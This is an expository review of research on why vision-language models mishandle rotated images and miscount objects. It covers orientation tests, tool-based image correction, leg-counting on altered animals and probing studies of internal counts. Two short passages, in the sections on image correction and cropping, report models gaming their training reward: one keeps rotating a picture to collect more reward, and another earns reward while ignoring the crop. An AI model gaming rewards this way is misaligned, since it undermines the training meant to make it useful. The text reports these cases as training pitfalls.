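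In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) predicted the angle of a picture or object from the vectors of four models with an average error below 3 degrees. They trained a separate predictor for each scene, using versions of it one degree apart, and tested it on other angles of the same scene. Their result shows that the vectors change in an orderly way as a picture turns, but not that the same pattern indicates the angle in every picture. A language model would need a more general signal. They also found that the information was spread over tens of thousands of values, which might make it harder to use.

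Models have trouble with rotated images partly because they struggle to work out what a rotation does, even when no image is involved. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed models short strings and asked what each would read when rotated 180 degrees (for example, "86" becomes "98"). Qwen3-VL-8B read more than 93% of the strings correctly in either orientation, but predicted the rotated reading from the original only 2% of the time. The best of nine models reached 6%. The models also struggled when given the strings as plain text.

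### Naming the alteration

*Visual Data-Type Understanding Does Not Emerge from Scaling Vision-Language Models* (Udandarao, Burg and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether models can recognise how a picture has been altered, including by rotation. It used pictures of animals to test 39 models on 27 types of image. The models recognised cartoons and sketches fairly well but struggled with rotation and added noise. Larger models were barely better, and the largest ones built on language models did worse than CLIP. The scoring may have put those models at a disadvantage, because the prompt was only "Describe the image", and a good description of a rotated picture need not mention the rotation.

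Anis, Ali and Sarfraz (2025), in *On the Limitations of Vision-Language Models in Understanding Image Transforms*, looked more closely at CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model from Google. They altered captioned photographs in 24 ways and added a description of the change to each caption, such as "this image has decreased sharpness". They then ran three experiments:

1. With the extended caption fixed, they checked whether it matched the altered photograph better than the original. It did so in only 41 to 47% of cases, slightly worse than a coin toss.
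2. With the altered photograph fixed, they checked whether it matched the extended caption better than the plain one. CLIP passed in 98 to nearly 100% of cases, and the two SigLIP models in 64% and 47%.
3. They had the models choose the right description from 27. The models ranked it first in 2.8 to 3.6% of cases and among the top five in 15 to 18%.

In the third experiment, the models did no better than guessing, which would rank the correct answer first 3.7% of the time (1 in 27) and in the top five 18.5% of the time.

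CLIP's near-perfect score in the second experiment probably doesn't show that it recognizes the change. If the extra words raise the similarity score for any photograph, CLIP will select the longer caption every time. The first experiment fits this explanation, because the caption stays the same and CLIP's advantage disappears. Adding a false description to the caption would be a simple way to test this.

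Anis and colleagues argue that models trained to be invariant may lose explicit knowledge of transformations. They did not test this, which would require comparing models trained with and without encouragement towards invariance, such as training on altered copies of images. The linear classifiers show that CLIP's image vectors retain the angle of a rotated character, which is evidence against the strongest version of the claim. The problem is more likely to lie in how CLIP links pictures to words. Web captions seldom mention that a photograph is sideways or slightly blurred, so CLIP has little opportunity to learn what those phrases look like. Consistent with this, Udandarao and colleagues improved their models considerably by adding the image type to the captions during fine-tuning.

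### Rotation and noise in questions about relations

*When Relations Break* (Shin, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tests how altering images affects models' answers to questions about relations between objects. They conclude that even mild distortions significantly harm performance, but their rotations were full quarter turns. The table gives percentage accuracy on yes-or-no questions before and after a clockwise quarter turn.

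| Question set | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reefknot | 76.6 → 73.0 | 75.4 → 71.7 | 72.3 → 65.2 |
| R-Bench | 80.2 → 78.5 | 76.0 → 48.9 | 79.7 → 72.7 |
| MMRel | 89.8 → 58.8 | 90.9 → 53.3 | 64.0 → 30.5 |

The official answers stayed the same, although a quarter turn changes "left of" into "above". Shin and colleagues defend this by saying that people mentally turn the picture upright. But the questions didn't include an instruction to do this, and a model that describes the picture as it appears isn't making a visual error. Random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so Claude's 30.5% on MMRel suggests that many official answers no longer fitted the pictures, or that the model often answered neither "yes" nor "no". In their noise test, the same researchers excluded geometric corruptions because these would invalidate the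 official answers.

Shin and colleagues tried two remedies for rotation. Telling GPT-5.1 about the rotation in the prompt barely helped. Using a small orientation detector to turn the picture upright first worked almost perfectly. The detector was right more than 99% of the time, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on the four groups of Reefknot questions returned to within half a point of its level on unaltered pictures. The researchers call their remedies partial, which understates how well the detector worked.

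Noise, blur, pixelation and stronger colours at a low setting reduced GPT-5.1's accuracy on Reefknot by 2 to 12 points. Software that cleans up the pictures gave mixed results. On MMRel it reduced the loss from blur from 3.1 points to 0.5. On R-Bench the published losses are 9 to 12 points with or without cleaning, but they seem to have been calculated by mistake from the accuracy on unaltered images for MMRel (89.8%) instead of R-Bench (80.2%). Measured against the R-Bench figure, three of the four corruptions did not reduce accuracy and stronger colours reduced it by about 2 points, so there was almost no loss for the cleaning to repair.

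### Correcting the image before answering

Some models can make such corrections themselves. They write a few lines of code to rotate, crop or enlarge the picture, then continue with the result as a new image. *TACO* (2026) gives an example of a model turning a sideways photograph upright before reading the route number on a bus.

*TIR-Bench* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on 60 rotated pictures of text. The model read 8.3% of them correctly without code and 53.3% with code. In a second task, on rotated photographs, code raised its score from 33.3% to 77.3%. The gain on text looks larger because o3's score without code was unusually low. The much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 48.3% on the same pictures of text without any tools.

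Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Programming Vision*, trained models specifically to correct images. They started with about 5,000 worked examples written by GPT-5, then used reinforcement learning on about 40,000 further tasks to reward correct answers and the right choice of operation. Penalties for unnecessary steps were important because without them a model could turn a picture upright, keep rotating it to collect more reward and end with a wrong answer. The table compares the largest resulting model, CodeVision-32B, with the Qwen model it started from and two other models. Accuracy is in per cent, and the rotated scores are averages over turns of 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

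| Model | Text, upright | Text, rotated | Charts, upright | Charts, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.1 | 57.4 | 50.3 | 38.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.1 | 69.2 | 66.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 86.6 | 66.2 | 52.3 | 40.1 |
| CodeVision-32B | 87.8 | 81.1 | 57.4 | 54.2 |

The training reduced the loss caused by rotation from 20 points to 7 on text and from 12 to 3 on charts. However, it used the same rotations as the test, so the results don't show how the model would handle a page photographed at a 20-degree tilt.

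An experiment in *TIR-Bench* suggests that more training on rotated images is not enough on its own. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 to 15,000 rotated pictures of text. Accuracy did not improve steadily with more data when the model learned to read the rotated text directly, but it rose with the amount of data when the model learned to name the angle first and then read the corrected picture.

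Enlarging part of an image has helped much less than turning a page upright. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) reports that three models trained to zoom did so on more than 94% of questions, but their accuracy rose by at most 3 points and sometimes fell. In *VisualNeedle* (2026), which tests whether models can find small details in crowded scenes, one specialised model's score fell from 9.0% to 7.7% when it could use tools, and another's rose from 6.0% to 8.3%. Turning a page upright makes nearly all of its text easier to read, while zooming helps only if the model picks the right spot and the full view was too coarse.

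A model can crop the right part of an image and still answer incorrectly. *ViRA* (2026) tests models on high-resolution images and on altered versions of them. In some examples, proprietary models zoomed in on the right object in an altered version but still gave the answer that was correct for the original. Training may contribute to this. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* points out that a model can often answer its training questions correctly while ignoring the crop, so it earns the reward without learning to use the crop.

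## Counting simple shapes and altered animals

To count four apples in a photograph, a model has to find each apple, include it once and leave out everything else. If it answers "three", at least three things could have gone wrong:

- The encoder failed to resolve the apples. Two were so small or so close together that the visual tokens don't record them as two.
- The model failed to keep the apples distinct. The tokens held evidence of all four, but the model skipped one or took two for the same apple.
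- The language prior overrode the image. The model gave the number it associates with such a scene, whatever the picture showed.

A wrong number doesn't reveal its own cause, but controlled changes to the image can narrow it down.

| Change | Cause it tests | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the same picture | Objects not resolved | Number and subject |
| Add more separate shapes of the same size | Objects not kept distinct | Size of each shape, and no familiar subject |
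| Add one part to a familiar thing, or write its name above the picture | Language prior | Nearly everything else |

### Plain shapes

Plain shapes have no usual number, so they remove most of the language prior. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, October 2025) used them in a test called VLMCountBench. A program scattered outlined triangles, squares and circles over a white canvas of 640 by 480 pixels. The shapes were all the same size and never overlapped. Each picture contained one, two or three types of shape, with 1 to 20 of each type, and the model had to count each type. The table shows the percentage of these counts that were exactly right, from 200 questions per column.

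| Model | One type | Two types | Three types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60 | 56 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 | 54 | 30 |
| GLM-4.5V | 56 | 49 | 43 |
| Ernie 4.5 | 52 | 43 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 39 | 23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 38 | 33 | 25 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 29 | 22 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26 | 21 | 22 |
| Average | 45 | 40 | 31 |

Even the best model miscounted 40% of the time when a picture contained only one type of shape, so Guo and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that models count reliably in this case. The model's errors were small, however, averaging 4% of the true number.

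They also conclude that the models miscount because the pictures mix different types of shape. But the pictures with three types contained about 31 shapes on average, compared with about 10 in those with one type. The models may have miscounted because the pictures were crowded, which puts neighbouring shapes closer together and makes them more likely to share a visual token. Comparing the models' counts on pictures of 30 circles with their counts on pictures of 10 circles, 10 squares and 10 triangles would separate the two explanations.

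When each shape had a random colour, GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V became more accurate, perhaps because neighbouring shapes were easier to tell apart. Ernie 4.5 and Qwen, however, became much less accurate. Random sizes generally affected accuracy less than random colours did.

Guo and colleagues then tried two changes to the prompt and report that both reduced accuracy. In the first, they asked the model to count the shapes in the left half of the picture, then those in the right half, and add the results. Average accuracy was 39%, which they compare with 45% for pictures with one type of shape. If they used this prompt on all three kinds of picture, the proper baseline is 38%, and the prompt made almost no difference on average.

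The second prompt told the models to count one type of shape at a time, and average accuracy was only 25%. This may be because a scoring fault treated about a third of the numbers as missing and counted them as zero. Each model's accuracy was roughly two thirds of its overall score under the original prompt, and the average error grew by about as much as such a fault would cause.

Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) show more clearly, in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, how the number of objects affects counting accuracy. They drew up to 50 separate objects on a plain background and changed one property at a time. With fewer than ten objects, most of the open models they tested were off by less than 10% of the true number. The error grew steadily with the number of objects, and faster above 30.

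Patterned backgrounds also caused large errors, partly because the question was vague. When asked to count the "distinct objects", Qwen2.5-7B was off by an average of 64% on patterned backgrounds, compared with 24% on plain coloured ones. When the question also named a colour, the error on patterned backgrounds fell to about 21%. The model had probably been counting stripes or squares in the pattern as objects.

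### Favourite numbers

Models give some numbers as answers more often than others, even when counting plain shapes. Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues (2026) made 2,600 short videos for *CountVideoBench*, in which a camera turns to view 5 to 50 cubes or spheres of a single colour. They gave each model ten frames per video and asked for the number of objects.

The open model LLaVA-Video-7B gave one of five answers (10, 12, 20, 30 or 50) about 80% of the time. It was right for 95% of the videos with 20 objects but for none of those with 40, because it never answered "40". A test that used only videos with 20 objects would have made the model seem excellent at counting.

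Cubes have no usual number, so this preference can't come from knowledge about cubes. The model may roughly estimate the quantity and then give a number it tends to produce. A repeated wrong answer is therefore only weak evidence of a prior about the subject, unless the test also shows that the answer changes with the subject.

### Animals with an extra leg

The best-known test of priors in counting, *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) by Vo, Dang and colleagues, uses altered images of familiar things. The researchers had a language model list 100 well-known animals, then used the image generator Gemini 2.0 Flash to draw each one from the side and add a leg. They checked the results by hand and kept 91 animals: 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They also altered the logos of three car brands and two shoe brands, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo,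 and placed them on realistic cars and shoes.

They asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" All five correctly answered every question about a smaller set of unaltered pictures. The table gives the average percentage of each kind of answer for the altered pictures.

| Answer | Animals' legs | Logos |
|---|---|---|
| Correct number | 2.1 | 6.1 |
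| Usual number | 94.1 | 93.0 |
| Another wrong number | 3.7 | 0.9 |

The often-quoted average accuracy of 17% covers seven tasks, including chessboards, flags and patterned grids. One of the seven consists of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which guessing scores 50%. Without the illusion task, the average is 11%.

People who saw a picture of an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 94% of the time, so the alterations were not too hard to see. When people saw the picture for only a fifth of a second, they were right half the time and gave the animal's usual number of legs 34% of the time, so people also fall back on what they know when they get only a glimpse.

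A model can answer "four" for an ordinary dog without using the legs in the image, so the perfect score shows only that the models have learned how many legs dogs have. The fall from 100% to 2% therefore doesn't measure a loss of counting ability.

Adding a single leg creates another ambiguity, because a model that overlooks one of a dog's five legs will answer "four", which is also the usual number. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by including larger changes, such as a giraffe with five heads or a car with six wheels. It has 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, also made with an image generator and checked by hand. Each question offers four numbers, including the usual one and the correct one.

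Across 16 models, accuracy averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these scores use the majority vote of 25 people per picture, which hides individual mistakes. The models chose the usual number in 77% of their errors, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked evenly among the three wrong options. When they answered without options, they still gave the usual number in about 74% of their errors.

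Models chose the usual number for 64 to 67% of pictures with parts removed, but only 22 to 36% of those with parts added. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook than an extra one. A model might also treat a missing leg as hidden behind another, which is often reasonable for a photograph taken from the side.

### Separating the prior from other causes

Poor resolution explains little of the failure on familiar subjects. Vo and colleagues tested every picture at three sizes, 384, 768 and 1,152 pixels on the longer side. Average accuracy rose only from 15.4% at the smallest size to 18.3% at the largest. Resolution may matter more for the car logos, which take up a small part of the picture. Accuracy was 0.4% on car logos and 17.6% on shoe logos.

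To test the prior directly, the researchers wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above each picture and left the rest unchanged. Average accuracy fell from 17.1% to 12.6%. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced specific names in their questions with general ones, such as "animal" for "parrot", and found almost no change. The picture alone is evidently enough to lead models to give the usual number, and a written name strengthens the effect.

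A small control experiment by Vo and colleagues supports the same conclusion. A small LLaVA model did no better than chance at telling four-legged from five-legged mammals (49.7%), but scored 65.5% at telling four plain rectangles from five. Both tasks compared four with five, but only the mammals had a usual number of legs to expect. Rectangles are also easier to see than legs, so the prior may not explain the whole gap. A probe on the encoder's output distinguished the two groups of mammals 95% of the time, although it may have picked up traces of the editing as well as the extra leg.

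Weakening the prior exposes other counting errors. Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds or replaced them with very different ones, then asked the same questions about all seven kinds of picture.

| Answer | With background | Without background |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 17.1% | 38.1% |
| Usual | 75.7% | 35.1% |
| Another wrong answer | 7.3% | 26.7% |

The usual answer became much less common, but correct answers replaced it only about half the time. Other wrong answers replaced it in the remaining cases. Reliance on the prior had apparently hidden a weakness in counting, because a model that gives the usual answer without counting makes no counting errors.

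Hints had a similar effect on o4-mini. The researchers showed it examples of a normal and a five-legged animal, then told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. It gave the usual number 13% of the time, down from 97%, but its accuracy rose only to 8% because most of its answers were some other wrong number. The same hints raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 10% to 61%, but it may not have counted the legs, since a model told that a mammal has an unusual number of legs could answer "five" after seeing the example.

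Models that mark each object's position do better on legs. Moondream-2B, a very small model, has a counting function that returns a list of coordinates, one for each object, and the length of the list is the answer. It counted the legs correctly on 74% of the altered animals, so most of the pictures contain enough detail for a model to find the legs. Marking each leg may help a model tell the legs apart and rely less on a remembered number. The method worked less well on logos, where Moondream scored 17%. Telling the five ordinary models to locate each leg before counting raised their average accuracy on animals only from 2.1% to 2.8%.

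Close-up views give mixed results too. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) added cropped and enlarged views of the altered part without telling the models what had changed. These views helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on average, but had little effect on several open models or made them worse. Cropping makes detail easier to see and also hides some of the familiar subject, so either effect could explain an improvement.

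### Scores of newer models

Newer models still miscount large groups of plain objects and still give the usual number for altered objects. The table lists scores on altered or plain objects, with the approximate date of each test or its publication.

| Date | Model | Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Average of five models | Legs of altered animals | 2.1% |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Legs of altered animals | 4.8% |
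| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Altered logos | 15.0% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5 | Altered counts, with the usual number made prominent in the prompt | 15.1% |
| September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Altered pictures in CounterCount | 47.5% |
| September 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | Altered pictures in CounterCount | 62.1% |
| September 2026 | Gemma-4-31B | Altered pictures in CounterCount | 64.6% |
| October 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 5 to 50 plain objects in videos | 25.7% |
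| October 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 to 50 plain objects in videos | 27.6% |

In July 2026, Sun and colleagues reported that GPT-5 scored 93.2% on ordinary counting pictures and gave the usual number for 84.5% of the altered ones. Because their prompts drew attention to the usual number before the question, the test also measures whether a model resists a misleading suggestion.

The higher scores on CounterCount don't establish that models have improved since 2025, because its pictures include food, flags and buildings as well as animals, and many of the changes are larger than one extra leg. Accuracy on altered pictures ranged from about 20% for insects and other crawling creatures to 82% for housing.

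Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score of all 16 models on the ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but on the altered pictures both it and GPT-5.6 Luna did worse than the two open models in the table. Ranking models by accuracy on ordinary pictures would therefore be misleading. Alzahrani and colleagues switched off written reasoning for these scores. Switching it on for four open models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.8 points, so the main results may slightly understate what the newer models can do.

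The video scores depend heavily on the number of objects. GPT-5.4 counted correctly in 95% of the videos with five objects and 7% of those with twenty. Its answers were within a tenth of the true number 70.5% of the time, much more often than they were exactly right. In most of the videos, at least one object leaves the view, so a model must also avoid counting the same object twice in different frames. The task is difficult but possible for people. Twenty people who saw the same ten frames were right 90.8% of the time on a sample of the videos.

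### What blur and restyling add

Blur probably worsens the existing causes of miscounting without adding a new one. It removes small objects and closes the gaps between larger ones. With less visual evidence of the number, a model may rely more on its prior. Any of these effects could contribute to the drop in counting accuracy on zoom-blurred photographs in the Multimodal DecodingTrust test.

But blur can also weaken the prior by making the subject harder to recognise. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything in their altered pictures except the parts to be counted. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.3 points, and the share of answers giving the usual number fell by 4.8 points. The effect of blur on counting therefore depends on where it falls, since blurring a dog's legs instead of its head and body would remove the evidence needed to count them.

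Restyling can make objects harder to separate by covering them with brushstrokes or other texture. Sengupta and colleagues found larger errors with patterned objects and backgrounds, which suggests that a heavily textured painting style would also increase errors. An image editor may also change the number of objects, and the Multimodal DecodingTrust paintings carry the same risk.

Ordinary photographs of familiar things are a poor test of how blur affects counting, because a model can answer "four" for a normal dog even if blur hides the legs. Blurring a five-legged dog by the same amount would show whether the model counts the legs. A model that counts them should become less accurate as the legs disappear, while one that assumes dogs have four legs would answer "four" with or without the blur.

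## Counting stones on Go boards: where the count is lost inside the model

When a model miscounts four apples, the evidence for one of them may never have reached the language model (lost evidence), or the language model may have failed to use it (failed readout). Fixing lost evidence requires a better encoder or a sharper picture, while fixing failed readout requires changes to the language model.

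Several groups have tried to tell the faults apart by training probes on models that miscount. They mostly conclude that the count is present inside the model and the readout fails. Their evidence comes mainly from clean drawings of separate objects, and some of it supports only a weaker claim.

### A small model that counts to 49

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) built a small vision-language model so that they could control everything it learned. Its task was to count the black stones in pictures of 19-by-19 Go boards. The number of white stones varied, so the model couldn't infer the answer from the total number of stones. Each stone was 14 pixels wide, the same as the encoder's patches, so each of the 361 positions had its own token.

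In the first stage of training, the language model learned to count up to 99 occurrences of a given letter in strings of 361 characters. In the second, the whole model learned to count up to 49 stones on a board while continuing to train on letter counts up to 99. It therefore learned to write the numbers from 50 to 99 only in answer to questions about text.

After training, the model counted letters perfectly up to 99 and stones perfectly up to 49. From 50 stones on, its accuracy was 0%.

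To check whether the encoder failed on crowded boards, Pang and colleagues trained a linear probe on its output. The probe takes the vector z_i for one position and returns 1 if it detects a black stone there and 0 if it doesn't. Its training boards also had at most 49 stones. Adding its outputs over all positions gives what they call the hidden number:

N_H = Σ_i f(z_i)

They compare this total with the true number N_G and the model's answer N_P:

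vision gap = |N_H − N_G|

language gap = |N_H − N_P|

Suppose a board has 60 black stones, the probe detects a stone at 60 positions, and the model outputs 49. The vision gap is |60 − 60| = 0 and the language gap is |60 − 49| = 11. If the encoder had merged stones so that the probe found only 49, the vision gap would be 11 and the language gap 0.

The vision gap stayed practically zero up to 120 stones, but the language gap jumped at 50 stones. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model represents the quantity correctly but cannot connect it to the right number word.

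### Detecting stones and adding them up

The probe results rule out a failure of the encoder on these boards. They show that each token encodes whether a black stone is there, but not that the model represents the total, because the researchers did the adding. A model can encode each of 60 black stones this way without representing the number 60 anywhere.

The raw image would pass the same test. A patch with a black stone is darker than an empty patch or one with a white stone, so counting the patches darker than a set threshold would almost certainly give a vision gap of zero without any model. Passing the test therefore shows only that the encoder preserved this information. Pang and colleagues also trained probes on both layers of the language model and got 100% accuracy, but if those probes detect single stones too, the same objection applies.

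Their masking test shows that the model uses the marks, at least on boards it can count. They hid the tokens corresponding to between one and five black stones from the language model. With up to three stones hidden, the answer almost always fell by exactly that number. With five hidden, this happened only about three quarters of the time, perhaps because hiding so many tokens disturbs the model in other ways. All these boards had at most 49 stones. It would be useful to also hide three stones on a board with 51. If the model then answered "48", the crowded board itself would not be the problem.

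A comparison task gives better evidence about quantity. The model received a board and a string of letters and had to decide whether the number of black stones equalled the number of times a given letter appeared. Training again stopped at 49 stones. On boards with 50 to 99 stones, accuracy stayed above 70%, although the counting model could not name any of these quantities. The model must therefore have used some information about the total when deciding, but this may have been only a rough estimate, which is enough to tell 75 stones from 40 letters. Unequal pairs that differ by one or two would be a stricter test. From 100 stones on, accuracy fell to chance, even though Pang and colleagues' introduction gives a comparison at 110 as an example of success.

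On boards with more than 49 stones, the model tended to answer "49", give a small number such as 5 or 6, or write nothing. Pang and colleagues interpret this as falling back on memorised answers. The small numbers may have a simpler explanation. The model writes numbers one digit at a time, and in its training on boards, no answer that began with 5 or 6 had a second digit. It might therefore correctly begin to write "57" but stop after the "5". If the 5s came mostly from boards with 50 to 59 stones, the model would have had roughly the right quantity and failed only to finish writing it.

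Pang and colleagues propose that the model represents number separately for pictures and for text. As evidence, they identified which attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) each task needs. The heads needed for stones and for letters did not overlap in 73.58% of cases. But the language model has only four heads, two in each of its two layers. If each task needed one head chosen at random, the two heads would differ 75% of the time, so the observed figure is weak evidence of separate representations.

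They also conclude that more data would not solve the problem. The experiment didn't test this, and the small model counted perfectly over the whole range it had trained on.

### Larger boards for a larger model

Pang and colleagues then repeated part of the study on Qwen3-VL-32B, using boards of 6 by 6 positions with up to 20 black stones. Each stone filled the 32 by 32 pixels of one visual token. They did not repeat it on any other large model because the other open models they tried could not count reliably even below ten.

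Qwen's accuracy on letters was perfect for small numbers and stayed above 50% for larger ones, and its wrong answers were often off by one. On boards, its accuracy began to fall after 5 stones and was close to zero by 15, but the probe's total was still within 0.1 of the true number on average. Probe accuracy was 99.4% at the end of the encoder and above 99% through the first 40 layers of the language model, then declined slightly over the last 20 or so.

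The 99% figure may be the accuracy for a single position, in which case a board of 36 positions would have at least one misread position about 30% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁶). That error rate is still too low to explain an accuracy near zero, so most of the errors more likely occur at readout.

Pang and colleagues see the same fault in Qwen as in their small model, but the failures look different. Qwen's accuracy declined gradually instead of collapsing at a limit set by its training, and its wrong answers varied widely. Its training data surely included pictures with more than five objects, so a lack of examples can't fully explain its errors. The prompt also asked Qwen to write a tally, such as a count for each row, before its final answer. It may have assigned stones to the wrong rows, a step the small model never had to perform. The masking and comparison tests covered only the small model,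 so the evidence shows that Qwen retains the stones' positions but not that it has a total.

### Reading a whole number from one vector

*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether the model forms a total. It applies probes to a single vector, the language model's internal state at the last token of the question. If a probe can read the number from that vector, the model itself has combined information from across the picture.

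They used two small InternVL2 models and two Qwen3-VL models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. Most of the pictures showed one to nine circles, squares or triangles of a fixed size on a white background, without any overlap. Each model had three kinds of probe, trained on the same vectors with different labels:

- the true count
- the count the model gave
- whether the model's answer was wrong

The probes for the true count scored above 80% and were nearly perfect on Qwen3-VL-8B, except for the simplest type, which fits a single straight line to the count. The true-count probes peaked in earlier layers than the probes for the given answer, which peaked near the final layer. El-Shangiti and colleagues infer that the models encode the right count well before they determine their answer.

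But more objects of a fixed size also mean more coloured area on a white background. A probe could estimate the number from the area, even if the model has no separate representation of number. Varying the objects' size, so that three large circles cover as much area as nine small ones, would separate number from area.

The error probes have a similar weakness. They scored above 90% on InternVL2-1B, but models make more mistakes when there are more objects, so a probe can predict errors from how full the picture is. El-Shangiti and colleagues explain the high scores of error probes trained on the vision encoder this way. The same effect could also account for part of the probes' success in the language model.

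They also measured whether the probes for the true count and the given answer use the same directions in the vector. The overlap was low, particularly for the more flexible probes, so they call the count "misaligned". But two flexible probes trained on the same labels may also learn different directions if they start from different random values. Comparing such pairs would show how much of the mismatch comes from the model.

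### Pushing the model towards the right answer

A probe can extract information that the model never uses, so El-Shangiti and colleagues also intervened in the model. Let w_c be the probe's weights for the count c, y the true count and ŷ the model's first answer. They changed the state x to

x̃ = x + α · RMS(x) · d, where d = (w_y − w_ŷ) / ‖w_y − w_ŷ‖

RMS(x) is the typical size of the values in x, and α sets the strength of the push. If a picture has four circles and the model answers "three", the formula pushes the state away from "three" and towards "four". The control experiment pushed the state in random directions.

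They tried this on InternVL2-1B, the weakest counter of the four. On pictures with mixed colours and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27% to nearly 46%. On two of the other three sets it rose by 6 to 8 points. Random pushes had little effect or lowered accuracy, and very strong pushes did harm whatever their direction.

The result shows that these directions influence the number the model writes, but not that the model already had the right count, because the researchers used the true count to choose the direction. Even with this help, the model got more than half of the pictures wrong. The random control doesn't show whether the model had the right count either. A better control would push towards a wrong number, such as "seven" for four circles. If the model then answered "seven" just as often, the directions would control number words in general rather than reveal a count the model already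 had.

The same researchers used their error probes to decide when to ask a model again. If a probe predicted an error, they gave the model its first answer back, told it "That's definitely wrong" and asked for the correct count. The average gain was 5.3 percentage points, and the largest was 15.6, for InternVL2-4B on mixed colours and shapes (from 34.6% to 50.2%).

In that best case, the probe did not improve accuracy, since asking again about every picture also gave 50.9%. For the three larger models, the two methods never differed by more than about 3 points on any set of pictures. The probe helped accuracy mainly for InternVL2-1B, which often became less accurate when the researchers asked again about every picture. The probe also saves computation, because asking again about every picture requires a second run for each one.

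The second prompt also rules out one of nine possible answers, so a model guessing at random among the other eight would be right 12.5% of the time. InternVL2-1B corrected between 8% and 17% of the errors that the probes caught, so it may have been guessing. Qwen3-VL-8B corrected 25% to 61%, which suggests that it had better evidence than its first answer reflected. But it could also have switched to a number next to its first answer, which is a good guess when most errors are small.

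### Retraining only the last step

In *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025) tested whether the fault lies in the output layer, which turns the language model's final vector into a score for each possible next word. They trained a linear probe to predict the count from that vector, using pictures of one to nine coloured shapes on a black grid. For LLaVA-OneVision, the probe was nearly perfect, while the model's own answers were about 30 points less accurate.

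The probe's score may be too high. The pictures show 729 arrangements, each drawn in 24 combinations of shape and colour. Unless the researchers kept all versions of an arrangement together when they split the pictures into training and test sets, the probe could get counts right by matching test pictures to training pictures of the same arrangement.

Their next experiment avoids this problem. They retrained only the output layer and tested it with new positions and new combinations of shape and colour. The table gives accuracy on the drawings in per cent and the gain on photographs, for which they retrained the layer separately.

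| Model | Drawings, before | Drawings, after | Gain on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 52.3 | 73.5 | 3.4 points |
| LLaVA-Interleave | 45.7 | 66.6 | 4.7 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.5 | 81.1 | 3.6 points |
| PaliGemma 2 | 74.9 | 89.3 | 7.6 points |
| Qwen2-VL | 64.7 | 80.1 | 3.0 points |

The largest gain was 21 points, and the average was 17 on drawings and 4.5 on photographs. These gains are the strongest evidence of failed readout on clean pictures. The retrained layer received no new information about the picture, yet it produced many more correct answers on positions and combinations of shape and colour that were absent from its training.

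The errors come from a mismatch between the final vector and the output layer that uses it, and retraining the earlier layers to produce a different vector might also have worked. So it doesn't follow that the output layer was, in Alghisi and colleagues' words, "the main source of errors". The smaller gains on photographs also leave room for other causes. Objects in photographs overlap and vary in size, so more of the evidence may be missing before the output layer.

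### Readable but unused, and used but unreadable

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* directly tests whether a model uses the information that a probe can read from it. It covers the altered animals, for which models tend to give the usual number of legs. A probe on a middle layer gave the true count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of such errors by Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 62.5% of those by the 7B version.

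The researchers then ran the 3B model on 197 pairs of pictures, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. They copied the model's state at the last token of the question from the altered picture's run into the normal picture's run, and measured how far the answer moved towards the altered count. Copying the state in the middle layers, where the true count was often readable, had almost no effect. A clear effect did not appear until layer 27 of 36. Even at the final layer, copying the state raised the odds of the altered count against the usual one by a factor of only about 1.35.

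A copied state in a middle layer may have had no effect because later layers took in the visual tokens of the normal picture and overwrote the copied state. In either case, as *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* argues, information can be available without influencing the answer, so it would be an overstatement to say that the model knows the count when it makes these errors.

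Probes can also miss information that a model uses. In Alghisi and colleagues' study, a linear probe on the average output of PaliGemma 2's encoder recovered the count only 51% of the time. Later, inside the language model, probe accuracy reached 99%. The language model can't have added information about the picture, so the encoder's output must have contained the count in a form the probe could not use.

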